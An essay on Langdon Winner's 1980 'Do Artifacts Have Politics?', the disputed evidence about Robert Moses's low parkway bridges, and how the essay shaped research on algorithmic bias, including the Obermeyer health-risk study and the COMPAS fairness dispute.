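# Langdon Winner's "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" and the study of algorithms

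## What did Winner argue in 1980, and is the bridge story true?

In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, an essay published in *Daedalus* in 1980, the American political theorist Langdon Winner argued that machines and structures can embody particular forms of power and authority. He thought people should judge them by this as well as by their efficiency and environmental side effects. By technology he meant mostly hardware. His main examples are bridges, foundry machines, tomato harvesters and nuclear reactors, though he mentioned in passing that an organisation installing computers might quarrel over programs and modes of access.

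Winner's question is now often asked about software. In the preface to the second edition of *The whale and the reactor* (2020), which reprints the essay, he noted that the idea now comes up in debates about artificial intelligence and the algorithms on internet platforms. His former "bizarre heresy" sometimes seemed to him "a weary truism". Many of the disputed systems are learned systems, whose behaviour comes from fitting a model to data rather than from rules a programmer writes. A lender, for example, can fit a model to the records of past loans instead of writing down the conditions for refusing one. Algorithmic fairness is the research field that defines, measures and tries to reduce unjust differences in how automated decisions treat people. When researchers say that algorithms have politics, they usually mean that the people who build these systems make choices that distribute power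 and advantage, and that these choices deserve some of the scrutiny a law would get; they seldom mean that a system favours a political party.

That usage follows Winner, who defined politics as "arrangements of power and authority in human associations" and what people do within those arrangements. A factory has politics in this sense because some people in it give orders to others.

Winner was arguing against two views. The first is that a technology is a neutral tool, good or bad depending on how people use it. Winner replied that a design can have consequences before anyone uses it. Drivers used Long Island's bridges to get from one place to another, and an observer could not have told from that use who was missing from the road. The second view, held by some social scientists, is that the technology itself hardly matters, only the social or economic system around it. Winner agreed that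 this view corrects naive technological determinism, the belief that technology develops by its own inner logic and then moulds society to fit. But taken literally, he said, it implies that technical things do not matter at all, and that an investigator who has found the power holders behind a machine need never look at the machine. He meant his approach to complement social explanation, not replace it.

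### The design claim

Winner made two separate claims. The design claim is that the invention, design or arrangement of a particular device can settle an issue in a community. It concerns flexible technologies, which people could have built or placed differently, with different political results.

Winner's first example is the unusually low bridges over the Long Island parkways, scenic roads leading out of New York City. There are about two hundred, a few with only nine feet of clearance at the kerb. Winner wrote that Robert Moses, who dominated public building in New York from the 1920s, ordered them low to discourage buses, which were twelve feet tall. White car owners could drive to Jones Beach, Moses's celebrated public park, but poor and Black New Yorkers, who relied on public transport, had limited access. Winner added that Moses vetoed a railway extension to the beach. He relied on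 Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses, *The Power Broker*, for the claim that Moses acted out of class bias and racial prejudice.

Winner's next case comes from the historian Robert Ozanne. In the mid-1880s Cyrus McCormick II put pneumatic molding machines into his Chicago reaper works at an estimated cost of $500,000. The machines were largely untested and, run by unskilled men, they produced worse castings at a higher cost than the old process. The company abandoned them after three years, but by then they had served to destroy the local union of skilled iron molders, whose organisers McCormick wanted to "weed out". Winner's wording is broad enough to cover this case, but it is a slightly awkward example for a claim about design, because the politics lay in McCormick's decision to install the machines, and Winner gives no sign that their inventor had a union in mind.

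Both stories involve a deliberate scheme, and Winner admitted that they sound almost conspiratorial. But he argued that a technology can be political without anyone intending it. During the 1970s, disabled Americans campaigned against buses, buildings, pavements and plumbing that shut them out of public life. Few designers had meant to exclude anyone, and Winner blamed long neglect. He still thought that justice required a remedy, and manufacturers and builders were by then redesigning many kinds of artifacts.

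The mechanical tomato harvester illustrates long-standing bias more than neglect. Researchers at the University of California developed it from the late 1940s, and bred harder, less tasty tomatoes to survive its handling. It cut costs by about five to seven dollars a ton, but its price of more than $50,000 made sense only for large growers. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, while output rose, and by the late 1970s about 32,000 jobs had gone. Winner called the job losses a direct consequence of mechanisation. It is less certain that the harvester caused the fall in growers, because other pressures on small farms could have contributed, but its price is an obvious possible reason. Nobody had plotted these outcomes, but Winner argued that publicly funded agricultural research had favoured large agribusiness for decades,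 so some people were bound to benefit more than others from its inventions.

Such choices arise first when a community decides whether to have a technology at all, and again when somebody decides on its features. Adding electronic sorters to the harvester changed its effect on the balance of wealth and power in Californian farming. The historian David Noble was finding at the time that two systems for automating machine tools, though similar in their basic components, had different consequences for the power of managers and workers on the shop floor.

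Winner also held that people have by far the most latitude when they first introduce a technology. Afterwards equipment, investment and habit fix the choice, and "the original flexibility vanishes for all practical purposes". He therefore compared technical innovations to legislation, because both set a framework that later generations live within. Of all the parts of the design claim, this point about timing depends least on any single example.

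### The inherent claim

Winner's second, stronger claim is that some technologies inherently bring a particular political order with them, whatever their detailed design, so adopting the technology means adopting the order. He called the arguments for this claim much more troublesome than those for the first. He took an early version of the claim from Friedrich Engels, who argued against the anarchists in 1872 that cotton mills, railways and ships at sea would need strict authority even after a revolution had removed the capitalists.

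Arguments of this kind differ in strength. Some people hold that a technology *requires* certain social conditions because it would not work without them, roughly as a car would not work without wheels. This necessity is practical, not logical. Others hold only that a technology is *strongly compatible* with certain conditions. Advocates of solar power in the 1970s thought it suited a democratic, egalitarian society because local communities could run it themselves, but they did not say it required democracy.

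The arguments also differ in scope, because Engels was writing about conditions internal to the technical system, meaning who obeys whom inside the mill, while the solar advocates meant external conditions, in the society around the panels. Even if a railway needs a chain of command, the country it crosses would not necessarily become more authoritarian. Winner complained that writers on these subjects were often unclear about which conditions they meant.

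The atom bomb was his clearest case. Because it is so lethal, it must be controlled through a centralised, rigid chain of command under any kind of government. Winner thought democracies had to work to keep this internal requirement of the system from shaping the rest of political life. He conceded that the bomb is a special case, and he was more careful about ordinary technology. The business historian Alfred Chandler had argued that railways and other large systems required hierarchies of professional managers. Winner accepted that such systems are highly compatible with central control, but he cited Swedish car assembly teams and worker-managed Yugoslav plants as evidence that other arrangements might work. He did not settle whether hierarchy was a requirement. He worried that people had come to treat practical necessity as overriding other moral reasons, so that someone who asks for democracy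 at work is told that this is no way to run a railroad.

Nuclear power was Winner's example of how a technology's internal requirements can affect public life. He argued that if the industry turned to recycled plutonium for fuel, the danger of theft would create pressure for background checks, wiretapping and covert surveillance of ordinary citizens as well as workers. He wrote that nothing is required "in an absolute sense" in a world of man-made systems, but he expected the reasons for adapting society to the reactors to seem compelling once the reactors were running.

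Winner ended with a "both/and" position, that some technologies are flexible, others are intractable, and a single large system may contain parts of each kind. Much of the political quarrel over a technology is about which description fits it. He thought supporters of nuclear power were wrong to treat it as flexible, and he doubted the claim that renewable energy is democratic by nature. Context also matters, since a ship at sea may need a captain and an obedient crew but at the dock needs only a caretaker.

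### The evidence on Moses's bridges

The bridges take up very little of the essay. In a 2015 exchange among historians of computing, to which Berry (2015) contributed, James Sumner counted three paragraphs on them, all derived from Caro. But teachers and later authors have made the bridges the best-known part of the essay, so the quality of Caro's evidence matters.

The German sociologist Bernward Joerges re-examined the bridge story in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* (1999). He found that the claim of deliberate design rested on two interviews, which Caro conducted decades after the parkways were built, and he knew of no earlier source. Only Sidney Shapiro, one of Moses's engineers, could speak to an order. He told Caro that Moses had instructed him to build the bridges too low for buses. Lee Koppelman, a regional planner, said he inferred the motive from the bridges' heights after driving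 under one and measuring the next at eleven feet with a yardstick.

He also offered an innocent explanation for the low bridges. Parks authorities across the United States kept commercial vehicles, including buses, off their parkways, a practice dating from the days of carriages. With no tall vehicles to accommodate and other roads available, Moses had no reason to pay for higher bridges. A railway had served Long Island since 1877, and Black New Yorkers could reach the beaches by many routes. Joerges thought bridge height was not what kept them away from Jones Beach, and he cited a 1951 report in which Moses called the 80-cent one-way fare a major deterrent to low-income families.

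The ban on commercial traffic is a serious objection, but it does not fully support Joerges's conclusion that Moses could hardly have admitted buses even if he had wanted to. Joerges also reported an exception, the parkway from Washington to Mount Vernon, where the bus lobby won access after a long fight, so rules of this kind can change. Ein Habar (2023), in *Path Dependence*, describes the Long Island parkways as a physical constraint that enforces a legal restriction. This suggests that a later official could lift the ban with a signature but would have to rebuild the bridges before a tall bus could pass.

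The existence of other routes is a stronger objection to versions of the story in which buses could never reach the beach than to Caro's. In the passage from *The Power Broker* quoted in NYC Urbanism's *Robert Moses' Low Parkway Bridges*, Caro writes that buses had to take local roads, which made the trip "discouragingly long and arduous", and that Black groups who chartered buses found it very hard to get permits for the state parks.

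As a joke, Steve Woolgar and Geoff Cooper, two sociologists who replied to Joerges in the same journal issue, printed a bus timetable at the end of their article. Berry recounts that they had discussed with the editor whether to publish it alone, as "the shortest definitive refutation ever published". The timetable refutes the claim that the bridges sealed off Jones Beach, but not the claim that Moses made the journey slow.

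Woolgar and Cooper called the bridge story an urban legend, which people will keep retelling in new forms and which no evidence about Moses's true intentions can settle. They did not want to refute anybody. In their view artifacts are ambivalent, open to more than one reading, and Winner had told the story in a way that shut out that argument. Joerges replied in *Scams Cannot be Busted* (1999) that urban legends have no author and no traceable documents, whereas this tale has both. He preferred to call it a parable, a simple story that carries a doctrine. He expected people to cite it less over time, but later retellings in papers on algorithms have not borne out that forecast. He also denied that his main aim was to prove Winner wrong about Moses. His deeper disagreement was with the idea that power lies in the form of things, because he argued that it lies in who has the authority to use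 and control them.

Thomas Campanella, a historian of city planning at Cornell University, had long doubted the bridge story. In 2017 he published a comparison of clearances on the 20 original bridges and overpasses of Moses's Southern State Parkway with those on 20 bridges, viaducts and overpasses on other parkways of the period. According to NYC Urbanism, Moses's engineers had copied the general design from earlier parkways in Westchester County, which also had low bridges. But the clearances on the Southern State were substantially lower. The eastbound average was 107.6 inches, just under nine feet, and four bridges were below eight feet. Campanella accepted that the ban on commercial vehicles had nothing to do with race, but the difference in height persuaded him that Shapiro had probably told the truth.

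In the 2021 *Washington Post* article excerpted by History News Network's *Fact Check*, Kenneth Jackson, a historian of New York at Columbia University, said flatly that Caro was wrong. Arnold Vollmer, the landscape architect in charge of the bridges' design, had given cost as the reason for their height. Jackson's objection is compatible with Campanella's figures, because a builder who wanted to save money could also have built lower than his neighbours. But his evidence is no better than Caro's, because Vollmer's account, like Shapiro's, is the recollection of a man who worked on the project, reported second-hand.

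City Journal's *A Bridge Too Far*, an opinion piece by a former student of Jackson's, points out that less than 5 percent of the city's residents were African American in 1930, so most of the people kept away by low bridges would have been working-class whites. This is further evidence against race as the only motive. It is much weaker evidence against class prejudice, which was half of what Winner alleged, and Moses could have held both prejudices.

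Measurements confirm the low clearances, at least on the Southern State, and the bus services and the ban on commercial traffic are on record. The evidence for Moses's motive is conflicting testimony. Shapiro's account is plausible, and the measurements fit it better than they fit Joerges's suggestion that Moses did nothing unusual, but they cannot show why he built the bridges low. Winner repeated the story in his 2020 preface, crediting it to Koppelman and placing the bridges on the Long Island Expressway, a different road.

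If Shapiro's account is false, Winner loses his most vivid example of a structure built with a hidden purpose. He keeps McCormick's machines, for which Ozanne had the owner's own words about the union. The harvester and the inaccessible buildings never depended on intention, as Joerges acknowledged in a footnote, and Winner's claim that some technologies are inherently political doesn't depend on Moses. Even the bridges would keep some politics in Winner's sense, since a low overpass stops a tall bus whatever the builder intended. Joerges's argument about authority is the more general threat, because he meant it to apply to any artifact. It is convincing for a parkway, where a rule already kept buses out, but weak for a flight of steps, which stops a wheelchair user who has every right to enter the building.

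## How did the essay become a standard citation in research on algorithms?

Winner's essay was famous well before algorithmic fairness became a research field. Joerges counted 151 citations of it in academic journals by 1998. Many people who write about software have cited it since. Some base an argument on one of Winner's two claims, while others borrow his title or briefly mention the bridges, and take their reasoning from elsewhere.

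### Office software and search engines

The anthropologist Lucy Suchman, then at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, asked Winner's question about office software in the early 1990s. In *Do Categories Have Politics?*, Suchman (1993) criticised The Coordinator, a messaging program that grew out of the work of Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores. Users had to choose a category for each message from a short menu, such as a request or a promise, and enter how the message related in time to others. The program tracked these commitments, warned of possible breakdowns and kept a record that colleagues could use to hold one another to account.

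Suchman argued that this scheme carried "an agenda of discipline and control over organization members' actions". She based her reasoning on the work of the sociologist Harvey Sacks, who had studied how people use categories to control one another. Adults class young people as teenagers, for example, but some of the young people Sacks studied called themselves hotrodders and decided among themselves who belonged. Suchman also used Michel Foucault's history of military discipline. She took her title and an opening quotation from Winner, but her argument did not draw on his.

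Her evidence about how people used the program was mixed. Winograd and Flores had reported large gains in productivity, but other field reports found that employees used some features and ignored others. If employees could ignore the labels, the design did not determine who controlled whom, and a manager who wanted the discipline would have had to insist on it. That fits Joerges's view that power lies with whoever has authority over a thing.

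Winograd (1994) replied that explicit labels resemble accounting procedures, which also enforce uniformity. People in a large, scattered organisation cannot clear up every ambiguity face to face, so he thought they needed some shared structure to cooperate. This is the kind of appeal to practical necessity that Winner distrusted. Winograd may well have been right about shared structure in general, but that does not mean an organisation needs The Coordinator's version of it.

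Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum gave the study of unfair software a vocabulary in *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996). They called a system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others, and they sorted bias by its source:

- Preexisting bias comes from social institutions and practices, as when a programmer writes a bank's old prejudices into a lending program.
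- Technical bias comes from technical constraints. If a screen has room for only ten results, whatever the program happens to list first gains an advantage.
- Emergent bias arises in use, for instance when a program reaches people whom its designers did not have in mind.

None of these definitions depends on Winner's argument. Emergent bias even complicates his advice to scrutinise a technology when people first introduce it, because someone inspecting it then could miss a bias that appears only after the users change.

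The philosopher Brey (1998) relied on Winner much more directly, applying the design claim to computer systems. He thought that existing work on the ethics of computer design focused too narrowly on software errors, safety, security and reliability. He credited Winner's essay with the insight that artifacts may have political properties, and proposed that computer systems also be judged by whether their design contributes to injustice, creates coercive power relations or curtails people's freedom.

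Two years later, Lucas Introna and Nissenbaum argued in *Shaping the Web* (2000) that search engines systematically favoured some sites over others, partly by design and partly by accident, and that this worked against the ideals that had won the web public support. The subject had shifted from a program that an employer bought for its staff to a ranking method that could affect what almost anyone using the web was likely to find.

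### Critical algorithm studies

Critical algorithm studies is research, mostly in the social sciences and humanities, on the social power of algorithms. In *Can an Algorithm be Agonistic?*, Crawford (2016) carefully summarizes Winner's essay for this field. She sets out both of his claims, uses Engels's cotton mills as her example, leaves out the bridges and mentions Joerges's criticism. She considers his most significant point to be his advice to study technical systems in context and with the help of political theory.

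Crawford then takes her political theory from Chantal Mouffe, who holds that conflict between groups never disappears from a society. In Mouffe's view, a working democracy gives opponents room to contest each other instead of seeking a rational consensus. She calls this contest agonistic. Crawford worries that many algorithms choose a winner and hide the contest.

She illustrates this with the website Reddit after the Boston Marathon bombing of April 2013, when users tried to identify the bombers from photographs. Hundreds of them voted up the theory that a missing student, Sunil Tripathi, was a suspect. The voting system made this the leading theory on the page, so it looked like a shared conclusion even though many other users disputed the resemblance. News organisations named Tripathi, who had nothing to do with the attack.

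But Crawford also warns against studying the calculation alone. Introna had argued in a later article that Google's PageRank favours the powerful, because links from pages that are already important count for more. Crawford found this convincing but thought it neglected the people who try to manipulate search results. In another of her cases, members of the forum 4chan voted their founder to the top of *Time*'s 2009 poll of influential people and arranged the first 21 names so that their initials spelled a message. The hackers got around both *Time*'s limit on how often anyone could vote and the test it later added to block automated voting.

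Crawford mainly took from Winner a question and a way of studying it. Her cases give little support to the stronger idea that an algorithm's politics can be read from its code, because much of what happened on Reddit and in the poll depended on how crowds used the rules.

Work on race and technology is closer to Winner's bridges. In *Public Computing Intellectuals in the Age of AI Crisis*, Connolly (2024) names the sociologist Ruha Benjamin's *Race After Technology* (2019) and the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini's *Unmasking AI* as recent examples of Winner's line of thinking. He writes that both books show developers encoding biased judgments that discriminate just as the bridges did. Benjamin uses the term "New Jim Code" for technologies that reproduce existing inequities while people take them to be more objective than older forms of discrimination. The comparison with Moses fits the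 result, but it could mislead readers about developers' intent. Winner's inaccessible buildings are a better parallel when developers have simply failed to think about some of their users.

Connolly also draws on the scholar Paltieli, who wrote that the bridges were political but that they "eliminated politics". To keep the same people off the beach by law, officials would have needed bylaws and police, and would probably have faced challenges in the press and the courts. Decisions inside software can escape debate in the same way, which is a good reason to worry about them. The bridges are an imperfect example, because Moses's parkways did have a public rule against commercial vehicles. If Caro was right, only the aim of keeping those people off the beach was hidden.

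### New versions of Winner's question

In *Do Abstractions Have Politics?*, Lin (2021) adapted the essay for teaching. Students of data structures, the standard ways of organising information in a program, usually learn to judge them by speed and use of memory. Lin, who teaches computer science at the University of Washington, wants them to ask about values as well. The method, affordance analysis, starts from an object's affordances, the actions it makes easier or more likely for someone who wants to do them. A chair, for example, affords sitting. Lin takes from the philosopher Michael Klenk the theory that artifacts embody values through their affordances. To support this, Lin cites Winner's claim that a technology can have consequences before any professed use and his criticism of people who think only the surrounding social system matters, but does not mention the bridges.

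One of Lin's five cases is the priority queue, which always returns the highest-scoring item. A social media company might use one to decide which posts its moderators review first. If it scores posts by general toxicity, moderators may see personal harassment later, even though some users would find it more harmful. The example is realistic, but the queue would work equally well with any other scoring, so the political choice seems to lie in the score. The abstraction itself matters more in Lin's hiring example. A binary tree, in which each step has two branches, encourages programmers to ask candidates yes-or-no questions, and open-ended ways of showing ability may be left out. Lin concedes that programmers can represent questions with more answers in a binary tree, so this is at most a tendency. Klenk's recipe requires engineers to measure which actions an artifact makes likely, and Lin's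 illustrations include no such measurements.

Scheuerman, Hanna and Denton did a systematic study in *Do Datasets Have Politics?* (2021). They assembled a list of about 500 computer vision datasets, the collections of images that developers use to train and test systems for tasks such as face recognition. From these they sampled 114 publications that presented datasets, and analysed the texts with a structured set of questions and a search for recurring themes. They found that dataset authors valued:

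- efficiency at the expense of care;
- universality at the expense of context;
- impartiality at the expense of positionality, meaning openness about the standpoint from which someone collects and labels data;
- work on models at the expense of work on data.

This is better evidence about a discipline than any single story could be. However, it covers only what researchers wrote down, and a team may have treated its annotators well without mentioning it. The study also does not follow the datasets into use, so it cannot show who gained or lost power because of these priorities.

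Iason Gabriel and Vafa Ghazavi brought Winner into the discussion of value alignment, the problem of making AI systems act in line with human values. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) uses the Moses bridges as a famous example of how technology can "lock in" values. A footnote adds a case with a clearer record, in which Atlanta mayor Bill Hartsfield said that Interstate 20 was to be "the boundary between the white and Negro communities".

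Gabriel and Ghazavi also connect AI with Winner's claim that some technologies are inherently political. They cite the historian Yuval Noah Harari's suggestion that AI favours centralised government because it needs large datasets and much computing power. In Winner's terms this is a claim of compatibility, since Harari says "favours" and not "requires", and it concerns the society around the technology. Gabriel and Ghazavi also cite a contrasting view by Andrew Trask and do not try to decide between the two.

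Their main conclusion does not depend on the bridge example. Any large-scale technology makes some outcomes more likely and others less likely, so they hold that its designers bear some responsibility and should consult the people it will affect. Like Winner, they want this to happen while there is still a choice about whether to build the technology. They also think one can ask whether an AI system that responds to many different situations is compassionate, a question that older artifacts did not raise. A car's designers may have shown compassion for other road users, but it makes little sense to ask whether the car itself is compassionate.

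Damien Williams, of the University of North Carolina at Charlotte, applies Winner's argument to large language models in *On Bullshit Engines' Politics* (2026). He retells the bridge story at length and mentions some of its critics. He replies that people build their values into things "consciously or unconsciously", which makes Moses's intention less important. As an example from language technology, he cites the word models of the 2010s, which placed "woman" near "secretary" and "nurse" and far from "CEO" because the texts they learned from did so. One cheap source of such text was a collection of more than 600,000 emails from 158 employees of the bankrupt energy company Enron, some of which contained slurs or rated pictures of women.

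Williams is less convincing when he traces the harm Facebook does to women and girls to its origin as a site for rating women's pictures. A company's origins may shape its later products, but they are weak evidence about a ranking system that its engineers could have changed many times. The internal research and congressional testimony he cites are more relevant. He insists throughout that AI did not have to take its present form, so he is making Winner's claim about design, not his claim that some technologies are inherently political.

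### Citations and retellings

The committee that awarded Winner the Bernal Prize, an honour in science and technology studies (STS), called the 1980 essay his most cited article. Another sign of its standing is *Arrangements of Power* (2026), a 228-page book on his legacy edited by Fox and Cressman, which includes Williams's chapter. Another chapter, *Artificial Intentions*, listed on PhilPeople, discusses the inherent claim in connection with AI and government. In the opening chapter, *(How) Do Artefacts Have Politics?*, Longo and Coeckelbergh (2026) complain that philosophers of technology now focus too much on separate artifacts and their immediate social effects.

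Some individual papers connect the essay with FAccT, the main conference on algorithmic fairness. Lin combines Winner with *Roles for Computing in Social Change*, which Rediet Abebe and colleagues presented there in 2020, and Williams cites a 2024 FAccT paper on disability bias in the screening of job applications. Lin and Williams evidently read both literatures, but these examples don't show how often FAccT papers cite Winner. A citation total would not separate papers that depend on his argument, like Brey's, from papers that use it only as an illustration.

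Teaching probably explains part of the essay's reach. A contributor to the blog Culture Digitally remembers reading it in graduate school in STS, as an excerpt from *The Whale and the Reactor*, and says that people often remember it for its bridges. The essay actually came out six years before the book. Connolly also dates it to 1986, and he places Moses's low "freeway underpasses" in the 1950s, although Moses began the Long Island parkways in the 1920s. He says the underpasses "prevent" buses from reaching public beaches, whereas Winner wrote of discouraging buses and limiting access. These discrepancies suggest that people now repeat the story with little reference to the original, though they don't damage Connolly's argument, which is about computing education.

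The meaning of "politics" has also changed, though less obviously. Winner meant arrangements of power and authority. Lin says abstractions have politics through the values their affordances embody, and Williams says every built thing contains some judgment about what is good and bad. The broader usage makes the claim easier to defend, since almost any design reflects a preference, but also less informative. For example, a programmer who prefers speed to readability has expressed a value without obviously giving anyone power over anyone else.

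### Winner on computers

Winner wrote about computers in the 1980s. "Mythinformation", another chapter of *The Whale and the Reactor*, attacked the belief that computers and easy access to information would automatically produce a better, more democratic society. He expected people who were already rich and well placed to benefit most.

In his 2020 preface, Winner hoped the example of the bridges would lead readers to look for other "underhanded schemes" in hardware and software. But he called it "now fairly obvious" that material things can reflect political ideas, and said that pointing this out was not his main concern. He wanted people to treat technologies as part of a society's constitution, and to ask what kind of common life they were making when they adopted a new technology.

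He was more impatient in his Bernal Prize speech that year. In *The Democratic Shaping of Technology*, Winner (2021) describes Google, Amazon and Facebook as examples of monopoly power, though he does not discuss AI. He recalls a day-long meeting in Washington where the Office of Technology Assessment, a small body that advised Congress, discussed the privacy of data in government and corporate computers. As he remembers it, the business representatives there generally felt that Congress should not limit the plans of profit-making firms. The Republican majority elected in 1994 abolished the office.

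Winner also criticised his own field. He said scholars had produced "a growing mountain of books and articles" on the oppressive power of technology companies. In his view, these works explained what had happened but left people unable to do much about it. He asked why Shoshana Zuboff, whose *Surveillance Capitalism* he admired, had not warned the public years earlier, when there might still have been time to limit the companies' power. He proposed reviving the Office of Technology Assessment and adding a citizens' council in each of the 435 congressional districts, perhaps with members chosen at random, to research new technologies and organise public debates about them.

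## How can a machine learning system contain a political choice?

Winner wanted people to question a technology while they could still change it. For a machine learning system, that means questioning its builders' decisions about whether to build a model at all, what it should predict, which data and categories to use, what counts as a mistake, what score should trigger action, and what happens to the people it picks out. Data can inform each decision but rarely settle it, because the decision also depends partly on what the system is for or whose losses matter more.

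### Whether to build, and what to predict

Green (2018), in *Data Science as Political Action*, argues that the decision to build is engineers' business too, though many of them regard it as somebody else's. He uses the political scientist Harold Lasswell's definition of politics as "who gets what, when, how", which is broader than Winner's because it covers money and status as well as authority. He also quotes Winner's comparison of inventions with legislation, and retells the bridge story as fact while noting that it is controversial.

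Green's main example is predictive policing, software that uses past crime records to forecast where crime will happen. Critics often object that the records reflect heavier enforcement in minority neighbourhoods. Green thinks a deeper problem would remain even with better records. He writes that employers who withhold wages take more than all other thieves combined, but the police rarely pursue them, so wage theft hardly comes up in discussions of predictive policing. A city that buys the software accepts a view of which crimes matter and decides that more policing is the answer. Residents of the patrolled districts gain if crime falls, but they also face more stops and arrests. The city cannot decide from crime figures alone whether to spend the money on patrols or on wage inspectors.

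Green also argues that a data scientist who tries to stay neutral ends up supporting the status quo. The argument is plausible when an existing institution hires the data scientist to make it work better. But it doesn't show that the institution is unjust, and Green's view that discrimination is endemic to policing needs a separate defence. Someone could agree that building the software is a political decision and still favour building it.

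People who decide to build a model must choose a target variable, the quantity that the model learns to predict. It is often a stand-in for what they care about, and a poor stand-in can do a lot of damage. The best-known example comes from American health care. Hospitals and insurers use risk scores to choose patients for "care management" programmes, which offer dedicated nurses and extra appointments to people with complex illnesses. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one widely used scoring product at a large academic hospital, using records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The hospital automatically identified patients in the top 3 percent of scores for its programme.

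The makers had left race out of the inputs. They trained the model on insurance claims to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year, since sicker people generally cost more. It predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. But Black patients cost on average $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including practical barriers to getting care, mistrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. Because the score was based on predicted costs, a Black patient had to be sicker than a white patient to get the same score. At the cutoff for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. Even a perfect forecast of costs would not have helped, because it would have reproduced the gap in spending.

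To estimate how many people this affected, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the automatically selected group rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. These percentages describe the makeup of the selected group, not the proportion of all Black patients who get help. The simulation used the patients' actual illnesses, which a working model would have to predict.

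Another experiment by Obermeyer and colleagues gives a better idea of what builders could achieve. They trained three new models the same way, changing only the target. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost, 21.0 percent when it was the avoidable cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7 percent when it was the number of active chronic conditions.

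Changing the target from cost to illness made the model worse at finding expensive patients, which matters to anyone trying to control spending. The patients whom the illness model ranked highest accounted for 12.1 percent of all costs, compared with 16.5 percent for the cost model. Since the programme was partly meant to save money, the researchers considered cost a reasonable target. They measured how much cost and illness differ, but a hospital would still have to decide which one its programme should address.

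The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering about 3.7 million patients, and confirmed the result. Working with the researchers, it then tried a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost. This reduced the excess illness among Black patients with the same score by 84 percent. Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* reports that New York's regulators called on the manufacturer, UnitedHealth's subsidiary Optum, to stop using the algorithm or produce evidence against the study.

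The case has since become a standard test for researchers. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* (2022) uses it to illustrate the question of whether a target is an appropriate proxy for patients' needs. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) describes a tool, AEquity, that can compare the same three targets for bias using a sample of only 1,024 patients. The tool could catch the problem early, but someone would still have to think of the alternative targets. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) cautions that the findings come from one algorithm at one medical centre and may not apply elsewhere, but it overlooks the manufacturer's national replication.

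### Data, categories and objective

A model can also disadvantage people through its inputs. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* describes a study in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury all helped to predict strokes. These have little to do with strokes but identify people who use health care often, so a model that relies on them may work less well for people who rarely see a doctor. More data could expose the weakness, but only if the builders look for the people whom medical records tend to miss. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) returns to the care-management case to study how the choice of risk factors, and not just the target, affects which patients a model identifies.

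Categories are harder to correct with more data. Green criticises a University of Southern California project that trained a model to classify crimes in Los Angeles as gang-related. The researchers treated the police department's gang data as legitimate, although Green calls such data notoriously biased. If officers label too many young men in one district as gang members, a larger sample of their records will contain more of the same mistakes, and the people in that district will bear the consequences.

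People who check models for bias also need categories. Obermeyer and colleagues counted anyone who identified as Black as Black, including people who also gave another race, and left other minorities out of their main comparison. They acknowledged that this prevented them from studying patients with overlapping identities.

The builders must also choose an objective. In most machine learning this includes a loss function, a rule that assigns a penalty to each wrong prediction. Training then searches for a model with a low total penalty. Suppose a lender's loss function penalizes an unpaid loan five times as heavily as refusing a reliable borrower. The resulting model will refuse reliable borrowers more often than one trained with equal penalties. The lender can calculate what defaults cost it from past loans, but cannot determine from them how much weight to give the borrower's loss.

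Green takes a parallel from the historian Peter Norton's work on American streets in the 1920s. Cities asked traffic engineers for a neutral solution to the chaos that cars had caused, and the engineers timed the signals to keep cars moving. They assumed that efficient traffic benefited everyone, but they helped turn streets into places where pedestrians did not belong. The engineers could use traffic counts to work out how to shorten a driver's journey, but not to decide whether that mattered more than a pedestrian's freedom to use the street.

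### Thresholds and who bears the errors

Many models produce a score, and somebody has to choose the score at which to act. Lowering that threshold catches more true cases but also flags more people by mistake. In criminal justice, a defendant wrongly labeled high-risk can lose their freedom, while wrongly labeling someone low-risk can leave a future victim unprotected. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites estimates that the second mistake costs from 2.6 to more than 15 times as much as the first. Given that range, two careful officials could choose very different thresholds for the same model.

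The choice becomes more difficult when the proportion of true cases, or base rate, differs between the groups a model covers. This difficulty led to a dispute over COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk score. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that a high-risk score was equally reliable for both races. Chouldechova showed that both findings could be correct, and that the equal reliability led to the disparity ProPublica had reported.

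Suppose a model classifies people in two groups of 100 each, with base rates of 50 percent in group A and 20 percent in group B. In both groups, 80 percent of the people it flags are true cases, and it misses 20 percent of the true cases.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 50 | 20 |
| True cases flagged | 40 | 16 |
| True cases missed | 10 | 4 |
| Other people flagged by mistake | 10 | 4 |
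| Other people not flagged | 40 | 76 |
| False positive rate | 10 of 50, or 20% | 4 of 80, or 5% |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, and the model misses the same proportion of true cases in each. But someone who is not a true case is four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B.

Chouldechova gives the general formula. Let *p* be the base rate and PPV (positive predictive value) the proportion of flagged people who are true cases. FNR is the false negative rate, the proportion of true cases that the model misses, and FPR is the false positive rate. Then:

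FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

For group A this gives a false positive rate of 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20, and for group B it gives 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05. If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless the model never flags anyone by mistake or never correctly flags anyone.

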